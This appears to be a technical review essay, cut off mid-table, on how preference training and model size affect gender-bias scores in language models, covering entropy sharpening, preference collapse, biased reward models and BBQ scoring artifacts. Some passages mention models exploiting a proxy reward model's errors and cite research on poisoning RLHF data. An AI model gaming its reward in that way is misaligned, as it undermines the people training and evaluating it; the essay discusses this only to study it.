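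When two answers get equal rewards, even a very small $\beta$ leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. Anthropic's reward models seemed close to this case. The researchers had them score sentences such as "The CEO was a lady". Scores varied at least as much between words for the same gender, such as "gentleman" and "boyfriend", as between matched words for women and men. Based on this formula alone, RLHF should have done little to sharpen the models' gender associations, so this explanation is incomplete.

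#### Raters who prefer typical text

Human raters may supply the missing piece. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people prefer familiar and predictable wording, partly because it is easier to process. They model the reward as the true quality of an answer plus $\alpha$ times the logarithm of its starting probability. The optimum then becomes

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

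For answers of equal quality, this is the same as sampling from the starting model at the temperature

$$T = \frac{1}{1+\alpha/\beta} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

With $\alpha = 0$ the temperature is 1 and nothing sharpens. A temperature of 0.6 requires $\alpha$ to be two thirds of $\beta$.

To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of replies that human raters had judged equally correct and tested whether the raters found the more typical reply more helpful. They did, and $\alpha$ was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model was used to measure typicality. In four other datasets, the preferred reply was the more typical one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This result is less clear-cut because the pairs were not matched for correctness and GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one dataset.

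The preference is much weaker for a single pronoun. The estimates of $\alpha$ refer to the average log probability per token (a word or part of a word), so one token in a long reply has little effect. For example, two 100-token replies about a nurse might differ only in one pronoun, with starting probabilities of 0.70 for "she" and 0.30 for "he", a difference of 0.85 in log probability. At $\alpha = 0.57$, their rewards would differ by 0.57 × 0.85 / 100, or about 0.005, and a rater would pick the "she" version 50.1% of the time. A reward model could hardly learn such a slight preference from the usual number of comparisons.

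Even this slight a preference could have a large effect at the optimum, because Anthropic's $\beta$ was only 0.001. Dividing 0.005 by 0.001 gives about 5, and adding that to the log ratio would raise "she" from 70% to well over 99%. The corresponding temperature is about 0.15, far below the 0.6 that matched Anthropic's models. This calculation combines raters and models from different projects, so it gives only a rough idea of scale, but it suggests that Anthropic's training stopped well short of the optimum, that its reward models had not learned the preference, or both.

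#### Small majorities that become near-certainties

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, describe a related problem called preference collapse, in which a model almost entirely disregards minority preferences. If 51% of raters prefer one of two answers, a model that only maximizes reward will give that answer every time. The KL penalty softens this, but only slightly when $\beta$ is small. Under the formula above, a model that starts out giving both answers equally often will end up giving the preferred one 60% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$ and 98% of the time at $\beta = 0.01$.

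The penalty can also pass on the starting model's bias. If raters prefer the female nurse by 70 to 30 and the model already wrote about female nurses 79% of the time, then at $\beta = 1$ training raises that share to about 90%. Xiao and colleagues point out that this happens even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives the example of two synonyms. A person may barely care which one appears in a sentence, yet the optimal RLHF model would use one of them nearly all the time. A rater judging advice about a hospital shift may care just as little whether it says "she" or "he", even though these words are not synonyms.

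Preference collapse does not necessarily strengthen stereotypes, because it amplifies whatever the raters prefer. If raters mildly preferred female characters in every job, the model would shift toward women for both nurses and engineers. The raters' preference acts like a lower temperature only if it is stronger where the model's existing bias is stronger, as it is when raters favor typical text.

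#### Sharpening before training reaches the optimum

Training can also strengthen a model's preference between two options that earn the same reward. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the model has an adjustable number for each answer, and a higher number makes the answer more probable. Each update raises that number in proportion to the answer's current probability and to how far its reward exceeds the average.

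A hypothetical model writes "she" 35% of the time, "he" 15% of the time, and worse text the other 50%. Either pronoun gets a reward of 1 and the worse text gets 0, so the average reward is 0.5. One update with a step size of 1 adds 0.175 to the logit for "she" and 0.075 to the logit for "he". This raises the share of "she" among the pronouns from 70% to 72%. Further updates widen the gap because the logit for the more common pronoun keeps rising faster than the other.

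The KL penalty pulls the ratio back toward its starting value, but only weakly when $\beta$ is small. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure toward fewer outcomes to the goal of maximizing expected reward, which the KL term only opposes. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) also concludes that falling entropy is not specific to one algorithm. Anthropic's researchers thought their KL penalty had little influence during most of training and might have been unnecessary.

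This mechanism probably fits Anthropic's results best. It doesn't require raters or reward models to have any preference about gender, and its effect grows as training continues. But real language models share their parameters across all words and contexts, so the example shows only that such sharpening is possible, not how large it was.

### How sharpening could produce a reversal

Sharpening alone can only raise the log-ratio score. For a reversal, preference training must also reduce the bias itself. Suppose that training removes 30% of every log ratio, at every model size, and that falling entropy then divides what is left by $T$. The final score is $0.7/T$ times the original one, so it falls if $T$ is above 0.7 and rises if $T$ is below 0.7:

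| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Effective temperature after training | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Score compared with before training | 78% | 140% |
| "She" for a nurse, starting from 70% | 66% | 77% |

The 30% and both temperatures are invented for illustration. The example shows that a reversal could occur even if small and large models had learned the same thing about stereotypes.

The example also shows that Anthropic's result is ambiguous. A temperature of 0.6 with no reduction in bias multiplies the score by 1.67, but so does a temperature of 0.42 after training has removed 30% of each log ratio. Anthropic's RLHF may therefore have weakened stereotypes somewhat while still raising the score.

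Researchers could separate the two effects by measuring choices unrelated to gender, such as those between synonyms. If log ratios between synonyms grew by a factor of 2.4 (the equivalent of $T = 0.42$) and those between genders grew by a factor of only 1.67, training would have reduced gender bias relative to the model's other preferences. If both grew by a factor of 1.67, training would have affected gender no differently from those other preferences.

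### Longer training or larger models

Longer training can reduce entropy without any change in model size. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) compared versions of a Qwen model given different amounts of SFT. Entropy averaged 0.227 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) after one pass through the data and 0.120 after 5.8 passes. The difference grew during reinforcement learning, when by one measure the version with less SFT had 4.3 times the other's entropy after 10 steps and 12.3 times after 400. The rewards came from automatic checks instead of people's preferences, so the result supports Anthropic's argument only indirectly.

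In Anthropic's experiments, model size and length of training were not independent. The company had collected nearly all of its preference data from 52B models. This may be why training was less stable for much smaller models, whose answers were unlike those used to train the reward models. Some runs in a related Anthropic experiment also became unstable and ended early. To isolate the effect of size, researchers need to control for the difference in training, for example by comparing models at the same KL distance from their starting points. A developer choosing between a small and a large chatbot may care less about separating the two effects, because if large models usually train for longer, their answers will usually be less varied too.

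Model size might also matter directly. Zhang and colleagues found that human preferences generally agreed more often with the probabilities of larger base models. If larger models' probabilities are closer to raters' sense of what text is typical, training on the same ratings would reduce the variety of their answers more. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) also cites earlier evidence that larger models often give less varied answers than smaller ones. Anthropic's conclusion about training length is plausible, but these findings are a reason not to rule out an effect of size.

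Differences in training can also hide sharpening in large models. For example, Li and colleagues used smaller updates for their large models, which would tend to preserve more of the original entropy. A fair comparison therefore has to account for both the size and number of updates.

### Whether sharper answers are more harmful

At the temperature of 0.6 in the example, sharpening raises the number of women in a hundred stories about nurses from 70 to 80, and lowers it in a hundred stories about engineers from 40 to 34. This is worse for someone who objects to stereotyped stories, even though the model has learned nothing new about nurses or engineers. Sharpening changes nothing for users whose software always selects the most likely word, because the nurse was already "she" and the engineer "he" every time.

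The log-ratio score can exaggerate the harm, especially in very unbalanced occupations. If 2% of a model's carpenters are women, a temperature of 0.6 reduces that to 0.15%. The absolute log ratio grows by 2.6, more than four times as much as for the nurse, although fewer than two in every hundred carpenters change from women to men. In Anthropic's test, the 76 occupations together had 2% to 8% of the probability, an average of roughly 0.03% to 0.1% each, so a large change in the ratio between such small probabilities may affect few of the sentences that people see.

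Other measures respond to a lower temperature quite differently:

| Measure | Effect of a lower temperature |
|---|---|
| Mean absolute log ratio | Rises in proportion to 1/T |
| Gap between "she" and "he" | Rises, but cannot exceed 1 |
| Entropy of the choice between them | Falls, which counts as more bias |
| Winogender correlation | Usually changes little |
| Ranking of occupations by share of women | No change |
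| WinoBias gap, if the likelier reading counts as the answer | No change |
| BBQ score, if the model samples its answers | Falls if "unknown" is the likeliest answer, and can rise if a stereotyped answer is |

These differences may help explain why Ganguli and colleagues found almost no effect of RLHF on the Winogender correlation, while Anthropic's earlier log-ratio score rose. Measures that don't respond to temperature are better for detecting whether a model's associations have changed, but worse for estimating what users will see, because they miss the ten extra female nurses in every hundred stories.

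If sharpening is the main problem, developers need to restore variety, and training data that contradicts stereotypes may not be enough. Raising the sampling temperature to 1.67 would undo a sharpening of 0.6, but it would also make other unlikely words more common, including mistakes. Zhang and colleagues instead ask the model for several answers along with their probabilities. In creative writing, this recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. That figure measures variety in general, so it doesn't show whether the method would also bring back the missing male nurses.

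### Conflicting results from OLMo 3

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* seems to contradict the first step of Anthropic's argument. When prompts left the worker's gender open, the entropy of OLMo 3's stories was higher than the base model's after every stage of post-training, by about 0.25 standard deviations after SFT, 0.38 after DPO and 0.25 after RLVR.

But that measure averages the uncertainty over every word in a story, so it is almost useless for detecting changes in the choice of gender. A story usually involves one choice of gender for its main character, and an even choice between two options has an entropy of 0.69 nats. In a 300-word story, making that choice certain would lower the average by only about 0.002 nats. Changes in the rest of the text can easily outweigh that drop.

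The base model's stories were also much more repetitive than the later ones, and repetitive text has lower entropy because it is easy to predict. The base model was given different prompts, which may explain part of the difference.

Karouzos and colleagues found a large loss of variety in the same model family. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt from versions of OLMo 3 7B, on 15 tasks, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The two versions trained with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning kept only 34% and 38% of the base model's variety of meaning, though their wording was at least as varied. In short stories by one of these versions, the score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

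How much variety preference training removed depended on the training that came before it. DPO removed 23% of the base model's variety in one version but only 4% in the other, where SFT had already removed 62%. Versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning with automatic checks kept 93% on average. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't inevitably cause a large loss of variety, at least when the rewards come from automatic checks.

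The two studies disagree about stories even when both measure variety of meaning. It mostly rose after post-training in the gender study but fell by more than 60% in the study by Karouzos and colleagues. The studies used different story prompts, and the gender study combined four sampling temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0, while Karouzos and colleagues used only 0.6. Neither study measured the entropy of the choice between a female and a male character, which Anthropic's explanation depends on.

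In the gender study, lower temperatures produced more female characters. In its regression, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.2 multiplies the odds of a female character by about 2.5, roughly the same as the effect of SFT. This fits the temperature argument, because a lower temperature strengthens any existing lean, and the researchers deliberately included many occupations for which the base model already favored women. Some of OLMo 3's shift toward women could therefore be sharpening. For carpenters, where the model strongly favored men, sharpening should have reduced the share of women instead. The regression cannot test whether the effect reverses in such occupations, because it assumes that temperature has the same effect on the odds in every occupation.

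## Second explanation: larger models learn more from the preference data

Sharpening can raise a bias score even when the people comparing answers have no preference about gender. The second explanation assumes that they favor stereotyped answers, perhaps only slightly, and that reward models trained on their choices do too. Larger models would learn more of this preference from the reward model, so preference training would add more bias to them than to small models. Zalouk and Chen used this argument to explain why bias seemed to rise most in their larger models.

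The formula for the optimum of RLHF helps to show what the argument can explain. Let $b$ be the extra reward that a stereotyped answer gets over an equally good one, and let $\lambda(N)$ be how far training takes a model with $N$ parameters toward the optimum, from 0 to 1. Ignoring everything else that training does, the log ratio between the two answers changes by

$$\Delta(N) = \lambda(N)\,\frac{b}{\beta}$$

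Suppose that $b/\beta$ is 0.5, and that training moves a small model a fifth of the way to the optimum and a large one four fifths of the way. If both start from an even split, the small model gives the stereotyped answer 52% of the time after training and the large one 60%. But if raters prefer answers that avoid stereotypes, $b$ is negative and the large model improves more than the small one.

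Size therefore changes how strong the effect is but not its direction, so this mechanism can't produce a reversal by itself. It could if models learned two things from the data and one was harder to learn than the other. Suppose every model learns to avoid openly sexist statements, which lowers its bias score by 5 points, but also learns a subtler lean toward stereotypes, which adds 1 point in a small model and 12 in a large one. The small model's score then falls by 4 points and the large model's rises by 7.

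### Gender bias in preference data and reward models

In *GenderAlign*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) audited HH-RLHF, the public collection of Anthropic conversations that Li and colleagues also used for training. They found that the preferred answer was still biased in 161 (about 5%) of about 3,000 samples meant to reduce gender bias.

The 161 cases cover only preferred answers, so they don't show that the data favors bias overall. A reward model learns from the difference between two answers, so a biased preferred answer teaches it bias only if the rejected answer is less biased. If 600 of the rejected answers were biased, the data would on balance teach a model to avoid bias.

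Zhang and colleagues cite research in which poisoning about 1% of the data was enough to compromise RLHF. In that research, attackers insert examples that all push the model in the same direction. Mistakes by ordinary raters are less likely to be so consistent, and 161 answers are only about 0.4% of the 45,000 samples in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF.

Reward models provide more direct evidence, because RLHF trains a language model to raise the scores they give it. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* covers 27 reward models, five of them in depth. One test compared the scores given to Winogender sentences that differ only in the pronoun. Of the five models, one scored the male version higher in 73% of pairs, two scored the female version higher in 60% and 65%, and two had no clear lean. All five rank highly on a standard benchmark and their training data partly overlaps,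 so the researchers concluded that whether a model leans toward women or men depends mostly on the individual training run.

The models' results were much more consistent on stereotypes. StereoSet offers a stereotyped and an anti-stereotyped sentence to follow a given context. All five models chose the stereotyped sentence in more than half of the gender pairs (52% to 67%), though the lowest figure could be chance. In the wider pool, 12 of 16 dedicated reward models significantly preferred gender stereotypes and none significantly preferred the opposite. This is the best evidence that $b$ is positive.

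The raters' preference for typical text could explain part of this, since stereotyped sentences are often more predictable. But that preference should also favor stereotyped sentences about race, and four of the five models preferred the anti-stereotyped sentence for race. Perhaps the people who build preference data have paid more attention to racial stereotypes than to gender stereotypes.

Reward models with higher benchmark scores were not less biased about gender. Across 24 models, the rank correlation between this score and gender bias was −0.09 on Winogender. On StereoSet, higher-ranked models avoided gender stereotypes slightly less often (−0.37, p = 0.07), but this trend disappeared among dedicated reward models.

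Size doesn't clearly matter here either. Two of the five reward models are built on the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 and were trained on closely related data. The 8B model scored the gender stereotype higher in 64% of StereoSet pairs, and the 70B model did so in 63%. On Winogender, the 8B model leaned strongly toward men, while the 70B model had no clear lean.

The Winogender results also depend heavily on wording. Adding an instruction to complete the sentence changed 9% to 32% of the choices, and the 8B model's preference for male versions fell from 73% to 61%. Some of this is numerical noise, because processing the same sentences in batches of a different size changed 2% to 20% of choices. The StereoSet results for gender were steadier, and those that clearly leaned one way still leaned that way under the new wording.

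Neither test covers what happens when a reward model has information about the speaker. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) proposes a test that puts "I am a woman" or "I am a man" in front of identical answers and compares the scores. A gap would mean that the reward depends on who is speaking as well as on what the answer says.

### How fully models of different sizes learn the reward

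Zalouk and Chen based their explanation on the training curves of two models. During reinforcement learning, the 1.3B model's reward rose substantially and its KL distance from the starting model grew, while the 125M model's reward hardly improved. They concluded that the small model couldn't capture the preferences of Stack Exchange users well enough to learn from them, and that the larger model's greater drift might account for its increase in bias. They suggested stopping training once the KL distance reaches a limit.

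The curves fit the argument, but they don't show that the size of the trained model made the difference, because each model learned from a reward model of its own size. A 125M reward model may give scores too unreliable for a model of any size to learn much from. There is also no such curve for the 7B model.

To separate the two, researchers need to hold the reward model fixed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, did this with GPT-3 models. They used a 6B "gold" reward model in place of human raters and had it label 100,000 comparisons. Smaller "proxy" reward models learned from these labels, and the language models then trained against a proxy. As training continued, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell, because the language model began to exploit the proxy's errors. For reinforcement learning, the gold score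 followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ are fitted constants ($\beta_{\text{RL}}$ is not the KL penalty). Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta_{\text{RL}} - 1}$. The value of $\alpha$ was nearly the same for proxies of every size, while $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ changed smoothly with size. The size of the reward model therefore determined how far training could go before it did harm.

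The size of the language model mattered much less. With the same proxy, a 6B model gained less gold reward than a 1.2B model, partly because it started from a higher score. Both peaked at almost the same KL distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. If a preference for stereotypes is an error in the reward model that human raters don't share, this result suggests that a larger model won't necessarily exploit it more. Gao and colleagues tested only two model sizes and didn't measure bias.

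*Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) found a similar pattern at larger sizes. With a fixed 32B reward model, the average performance gain from RLHF fell from 4.4% to 1.9% as the trained model grew from 9B to 200B. But a smaller gain in performance doesn't rule out a larger change in gender bias. A 200B model may already give most of the good answers that raters want, and could still become much more likely to repeat the stereotypes that raters favor.

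The newest evidence is more favorable to the argument. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 8B to write stories using online DPO, in which the model keeps producing new pairs of answers and a judge model picks the better one. A separate 32B model, trained on Reddit votes for stories, rated the stories. The 8B model reached the highest peak rating when the judges wrote out their reasoning before choosing, but its ratings also started to decline earliest. When the judges answered directly, larger models scored higher.

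The early decline suggests that the 8B model exploited the judge's errors sooner than the smaller models did. But the decline occurred with only one kind of judge, and the errors concerned the quality of stories. Raychev and colleagues also found that switching to a larger judge could improve the results even when the original judge was already bigger than the model in training. This is another reason to be cautious about comparisons like Zalouk and Chen's, where the reward model and the trained model grow together.

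### Planted preferences in a 0.5B and an 8B model

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi directly tested whether models absorb a gender preference from biased comparisons in *BA-DPO* (2026). They took pairs of answers from an existing dataset and signed each answer with a first name associated with women or men and with Black or white people. Sixty simulated annotators, each given a bias toward certain names, then chose between the answers. An annotator with the average gender bias would choose an answer signed with a woman's name over an equally good one signed with a man's about 73% of the time.

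Before DPO, the models signed with women's and men's names about equally often. Afterwards, they used women's names almost every time:

| | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Women's names before DPO | 49.8% | 46.5% |
| Women's names after DPO | 96.4% | 96.7% |
| Factor by which the odds rose | 27 | 34 |
| Names associated with Black people before DPO | 51.7% | 52.1% |
| Names associated with Black people after DPO | 99.1% | 98.6% |
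| Factor by which the odds rose | 103 | 65 |

The experiment shows that DPO can turn a moderate preference among annotators into a near-certainty, but it provides little support for the claim that larger models learn more from the preference data. The 8B model shifted slightly more toward women's names than the smaller model did, but the difference is within the margin of error, and the 8B model shifted less on the names associated with race. In a separate experiment with real annotators, who tended to prefer longer answers, DPO lengthened the small model's answers by 96 tokens and the large model's by 68.

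These comparisons can't isolate the effect of size. The two models come from different families, so their original training text differs. Ferrara and colleagues also updated all the parameters of the 0.5B model but trained the 8B model with LoRA, which adds a small set of new parameters and trains only those. LoRA may limit how much a model can learn, which could hide an effect of size. A proper test would be to train several sizes from one family in the same way, on the same preference data.

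The planted signal may also have been too easy to learn. It was a name at the end of an answer, and both models learned it almost completely. Model size might matter more for patterns that are weak or spread over a whole text, such as describing men as leaders and women as supportive colleagues.

#### Separating bias from quality

Ferrara and colleagues developed BA-DPO (bias-adjusted DPO) to remove such preferences. It adds a term to the DPO loss for a single pair:

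$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(u + \theta\,(\delta_w - \delta_l)\big)$$

Here $u$ is the difference that ordinary DPO widens in favor of the chosen answer. The indicator $\delta$ is 1 for an answer signed by a woman and 0 otherwise, and $\theta$ is the annotators' estimated bias toward such answers. If $\theta$ is positive, the model learns less when an answer signed by a woman wins, because the bias accounts for part of the win, and more when such an answer loses. Pairs with two women's names or two men's names work as in ordinary DPO.

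With this change, women's names made up 54.9% of signatures in the small model and 49.2% in the large one, so the method removed 89% and 95% of DPO's shift, respectively. It did not reduce the quality of the answers, as measured by a separate reward model.

The method can't determine whether a preference is a bias. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the votes look the same whether every annotator has an equal bias toward an attribute or the attribute makes answers better, so the developer has to decide which attributes shouldn't count. By default, training also leaves an attribute's rate unchanged. If the model wrote nine in ten nurses as women before training, it would still do so afterwards unless the developer set a different target.

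### The same preference data at two sizes

Zhang and colleagues come closer to a fair test of size, because they trained two sizes each of Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 with DPO on the same data. One dataset was the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, which they had audited. Below are the scores before and after that training. For the two benchmarks, values further from zero mean more bias. For the human ranking, a higher score means less bias compared with other versions of the same model:

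| Model | BBQ, ambiguous questions | Winogender, average absolute correlation | Human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.2 → 1.3 | 0.43 → 0.36 | 1.58 → 1.91 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2.5 → 3.3 | 0.59 → 0.69 | 1.64 → 2.01 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 1.1 → 0.5 | 0.84 → 0.91 | 1.35 → 2.09 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | −0.3 → −0.2 | 0.59 → 0.53 | 1.57 → 1.96 |

In Llama 2, training lowered the scores on both gender benchmarks at 7B and raised them at 13B. This counts as a reversal with size within one model family, and would be expected if the larger model had learned more from the biased answers in the preference data.

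There are good reasons to doubt this explanation. The Qwen models don't show the same pattern, and on Winogender they show the opposite one. Llama 2 7B answered only 33% of BBQ questions correctly after training, the same as random guessing among three options, and random guessing produces a bias score near zero. The scores also come without margins of error. Human evaluators who compared the models' longer answers found less bias after training at both sizes.

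Differences in SFT can also be mistaken for differences in what models learn from preference data. In the experiments by Ovalle and colleagues, DPO after SFT increased bias against gender-diverse people only in the three larger models, where SFT had already raised it. DPO starts from the SFT model, so the larger models may have had a worse starting point rather than a greater capacity to absorb bias.

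### Whether better data helps larger models more

If larger models learn more from biased data, they should also learn more from data that opposes bias. The GenderAlign dataset can be used to test this. It contains about 8,000 short dialogues, based on 3,843 sexist or gender-biased texts from two existing collections and 404 passages from books about gender. GPT-3.5 turned each text into a question and an unbiased answer, which was used as the preferred answer. The rejected answer came from a version of Llama 2 7B that had no preference training.

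Human evaluators found that 99.7% of the preferred answers were free of gender bias and that 50.4% of the rejected ones were biased, so in about half the pairs the two answers differ mainly in quality. A model trained on the full set of pairs learns to write more like GPT-3.5 as well as to avoid bias.

Training on GenderAlign lowered bias on BBQ and Winogender in all four models, and people ranked their answers as less biased than those of models trained on HH-RLHF. GenderAlign still did better at both sizes of Llama 2 in a smaller experiment with 1,000 pairs from each dataset and the same mix of bias types, so its advantage didn't come only from its topics. However, the human evaluation favors models trained on GenderAlign because its questions came from the same source as that dataset.

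The benefits weren't clearly larger in the larger models:

| Model | BBQ, ambiguous questions | Winogender, average absolute correlation | Human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.2 → 0.3 | 0.43 → 0.37 | 1.58 → 2.51 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2.5 → 1.7 | 0.59 → 0.55 | 1.64 → 2.35 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 1.1 → 0.1 | 0.84 → 0.62 | 1.35 → 2.56 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | −0.3 → 0.1 | 0.59 → 0.44 | 1.57 → 2.47 |

The smaller model in each family improved more on all three measures. Qwen 1.5 14B had little room to improve on BBQ, and the result for Llama 2 7B is again unreliable because its accuracy was only 31%. Zhang and colleagues also used language models as judges. Unlike the human judges' rankings, theirs improved more for the larger model in five of six comparisons. One of these judges, GPT-3.5, had also written the preferred answers in the training data.

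By contrast, the debiasing in *GenderCARE* helped 13B models more than 7B ones. Better data can evidently reduce gender bias at both sizes, but it is uncertain whether larger models benefit more.

Other researchers have built DPO data for narrower tasks. *Detection, Classification, and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes preference pairs that teach a model to rewrite biased sentences without changing their meaning. Paraschou and colleagues cite work by Wei, Abdullah and Huang, who had models write morally ambiguous stories that differed in the main character's gender, and neutral judgments of those stories. Fine-tuning and DPO on this material reduced gender bias on the BBQ benchmark.

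### Effects on bias toward other groups

Training against gender bias can also change how a model treats other groups, which researchers call bias spillover. Paraschou and colleagues trained three models with DPO on gender questions from BBQ, then tested them on held-out gender questions and on all the other categories. Their training set had 7,694 pairs, about half of them from ambiguous questions. These are some of the accuracies on ambiguous questions, where "unknown" is always right:

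| Category | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 88.6% → 99.4% | 69.6% → 89.4% | 99.4% → 100% |
| Race or ethnicity | 88.7% → 95.3% | 68.5% → 80.1% | 94.8% → 96.3% |
| Disability | 76.9% → 79.1% | 50.8% → 46.8% | 91.1% → 95.4% |
| Sexual orientation | 92.4% → 92.3% | 73.4% → 67.8% | 96.3% → 94.2% |
| Physical appearance | 88.8% → 77.8% | 57.6% → 43.3% | 88.1% → 85.7% |

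Some of what the models learned about gender carried over to race, where accuracy improved in all three. But accuracy on physical appearance fell in all three, by 2 to 14 points. An overall average would hide this drop, because accuracy rose in every category when ambiguous and disambiguated questions were combined.

The models may simply have become more willing to name a person. When an added sentence supplied the answer, their accuracy on questions about physical appearance rose by 25, 20 and 9 points, in the table's order. Naming someone earned a reward on half of the training questions, and the models may have overgeneralized this to questions about appearance, which the training didn't cover.

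Accuracy alone can't show whether the new errors follow stereotypes about appearance. As with Sparrow, we would also need to know what share of the models' guesses fit the stereotype.

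## Third explanation: larger models understand more of the question and the instructions

To give a stereotyped answer to a BBQ question about which of two children is bad at math, a model has to connect the question with the stereotype that girls are bad at math. A small model that can't do this may answer almost at random, which makes it look unbiased. A larger model can make the connection and apply the stereotype, but it may also be better at noticing that the story doesn't give the answer and at following a request to avoid stereotypes. Measured bias can therefore rise or fall with size even if small and large models learned from the same preferences.

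### How random answers score zero

Because "unknown" is always the right answer to an ambiguous BBQ question, the bias score simplifies to

$$s_{\text{AMB}} = \frac{n_{\text{biased}} - n_{\text{counter}}}{n}$$

where $n_{\text{counter}}$ counts the answers that go against the stereotype and $n$ counts all answers. If a model picks at random among the three options, about 100 of 300 answers will fit the stereotype, 100 will go against it and 100 will be "unknown". The score is zero, although 200 answers are wrong. *KoBBQ* (2023), a Korean version of the test, points out that a perfect model and a random one both get a bias score of zero, and that only their accuracy differs (100% against 33%).

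Now suppose that a model understands a share $k$ of the questions and guesses on the rest. When it understands, it answers "unknown" a share $u$ of the time and otherwise follows the stereotype. The guesses cancel out, so the score is $k(1-u)$. Some invented values show how this could change with size:

| | Questions understood (k) | "Unknown" when it understands (u) | Accuracy | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
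| Small model | 0% | n/a | 33% | 0 |
| Medium model | 60% | 50% | 43% | 0.30 |
| Large model | 100% | 95% | 95% | 0.05 |

As the models get larger, accuracy keeps improving, while bias rises and then falls. Someone who tested only the small and medium models would conclude that bias grows with size.

Random answering can also make the effect appear to reverse. This may have happened with Llama 2 in the GenderAlign experiments, where the 7B model's accuracy was no better than chance.

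Results from models without preference training support the idea that stereotyping requires some ability. Parrish and colleagues found that 56% of the weakest model's wrong answers to ambiguous questions fit the stereotype, compared with 77% of the most capable model's. The share also rose with size in both model families they tested at two sizes, from 56% to 59% in one and from 62% to 68% in the other. These figures cover all the social groups in BBQ.

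*Beyond Bias Scores* (Manduru and Domeniconi, 2025) uses the term "vacuous neutrality" for low bias scores that come from guessing or other behavior unrelated to fairness. The paper tested nine instruction-tuned models with about 0.5B to 4B parameters, and all had BBQ bias scores within roughly 15 points of zero on a scale from −100 to 100. The three Qwen 2.5 models were consistently near zero, but their F1 on ambiguous questions was only about 16%. A model that always chose the same letter would get about 17% if F1 is averaged over the three letters, and the 3B Qwen model chose one option most of the time.

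Two of Microsoft's Phi models, however, combined low bias with high accuracy. Phi-3.5-mini is small, at 3.8B parameters, but its F1 on ambiguous questions was over 90%. Model size is therefore only a rough guide to how well a model understands the test.

A model's description of its choice as random is not good evidence that the choice was random. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) examined cases where models had to choose between groups and described their choices as random. Most of the models still favored a particular group, and most also failed to answer randomly when instructed to.

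### Anthropic's test of size, training and instructions

Ganguli and colleagues varied model size, the amount of RLHF and the wording of the prompt in the same experiment. They used eight model sizes: 810M, 1.6B, 3.5B, 6.4B, 13B, 22B, 52B and 175B parameters. All the models learned from the same human feedback, and each was tested after 50 steps of RLHF and then after every 100 steps up to 1,000. This allowed them to compare small and large models after the same number of steps, although the same number of steps can change some models more than others. In Anthropic's 2022 study, the larger models had trained for longer.

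They put each BBQ question to the models in three ways:

- The plain prompt contained only the question.
- The second prompt added a request to give an unbiased answer that doesn't rely on stereotypes.
- The third prompt also had the model write about how to avoid bias before it chose an answer.

Ganguli and colleagues call it moral self-correction when a model avoids harmful answers because a prompt asks it to.

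With the plain prompt and 800 steps of RLHF, the bias score stayed at or near zero until the models reached 22B parameters and then rose abruptly to about 0.20. At 175B, the request alone reduced the score by about 43%, to roughly 0.11. The request and written reasoning together reduced it by about 84%, to roughly 0.03.

Accuracy on the same ambiguous questions also rose with size. That is compatible with rising bias, as an invented example shows:

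| Answers per 100 questions | Random small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" | 33 | 60 |
| Fits the stereotype | 33 | 30 |
| Goes against the stereotype | 33 | 10 |
| Bias score | 0 | 0.20 |

The large model gives slightly fewer stereotyped answers than the small one. Its score is higher because it gives far fewer wrong answers that go against the stereotype.

Guessing probably doesn't explain all of the low bias scores in Anthropic's smaller models. When an added sentence supplied the answer, the models were accurate enough that the researchers considered the bias scores meaningful. But a model that can find an answer in the text may be unable to connect a question with a stereotype when the text gives no answer, so these models could still have been guessing on the ambiguous questions.

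The results are strong evidence that the effect of RLHF does not reverse with model size on this test. At 175B, more RLHF lowered the bias score with all three prompts, and most with the simple request. The reduction was greater at 175B than at any other size.

These results are weaker evidence about gender than about other groups. Bias was strongest for age, disability, nationality, physical appearance, religion and socioeconomic status. It was fairly low for gender identity even with the plain prompt, so RLHF and the request had little bias to reduce. Ganguli and colleagues suspect that people who tried to provoke harmful answers during RLHF data collection often chose gender, race and sexual orientation as topics.

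### Why people can cite the study for opposite conclusions

One reader could cite this study as evidence that larger models are more biased, and another as evidence that RLHF helps larger models most. Both would be right. These invented BBQ scores follow the same pattern as Anthropic's:

| RLHF steps | 13B | 175B |
|---|---|---|
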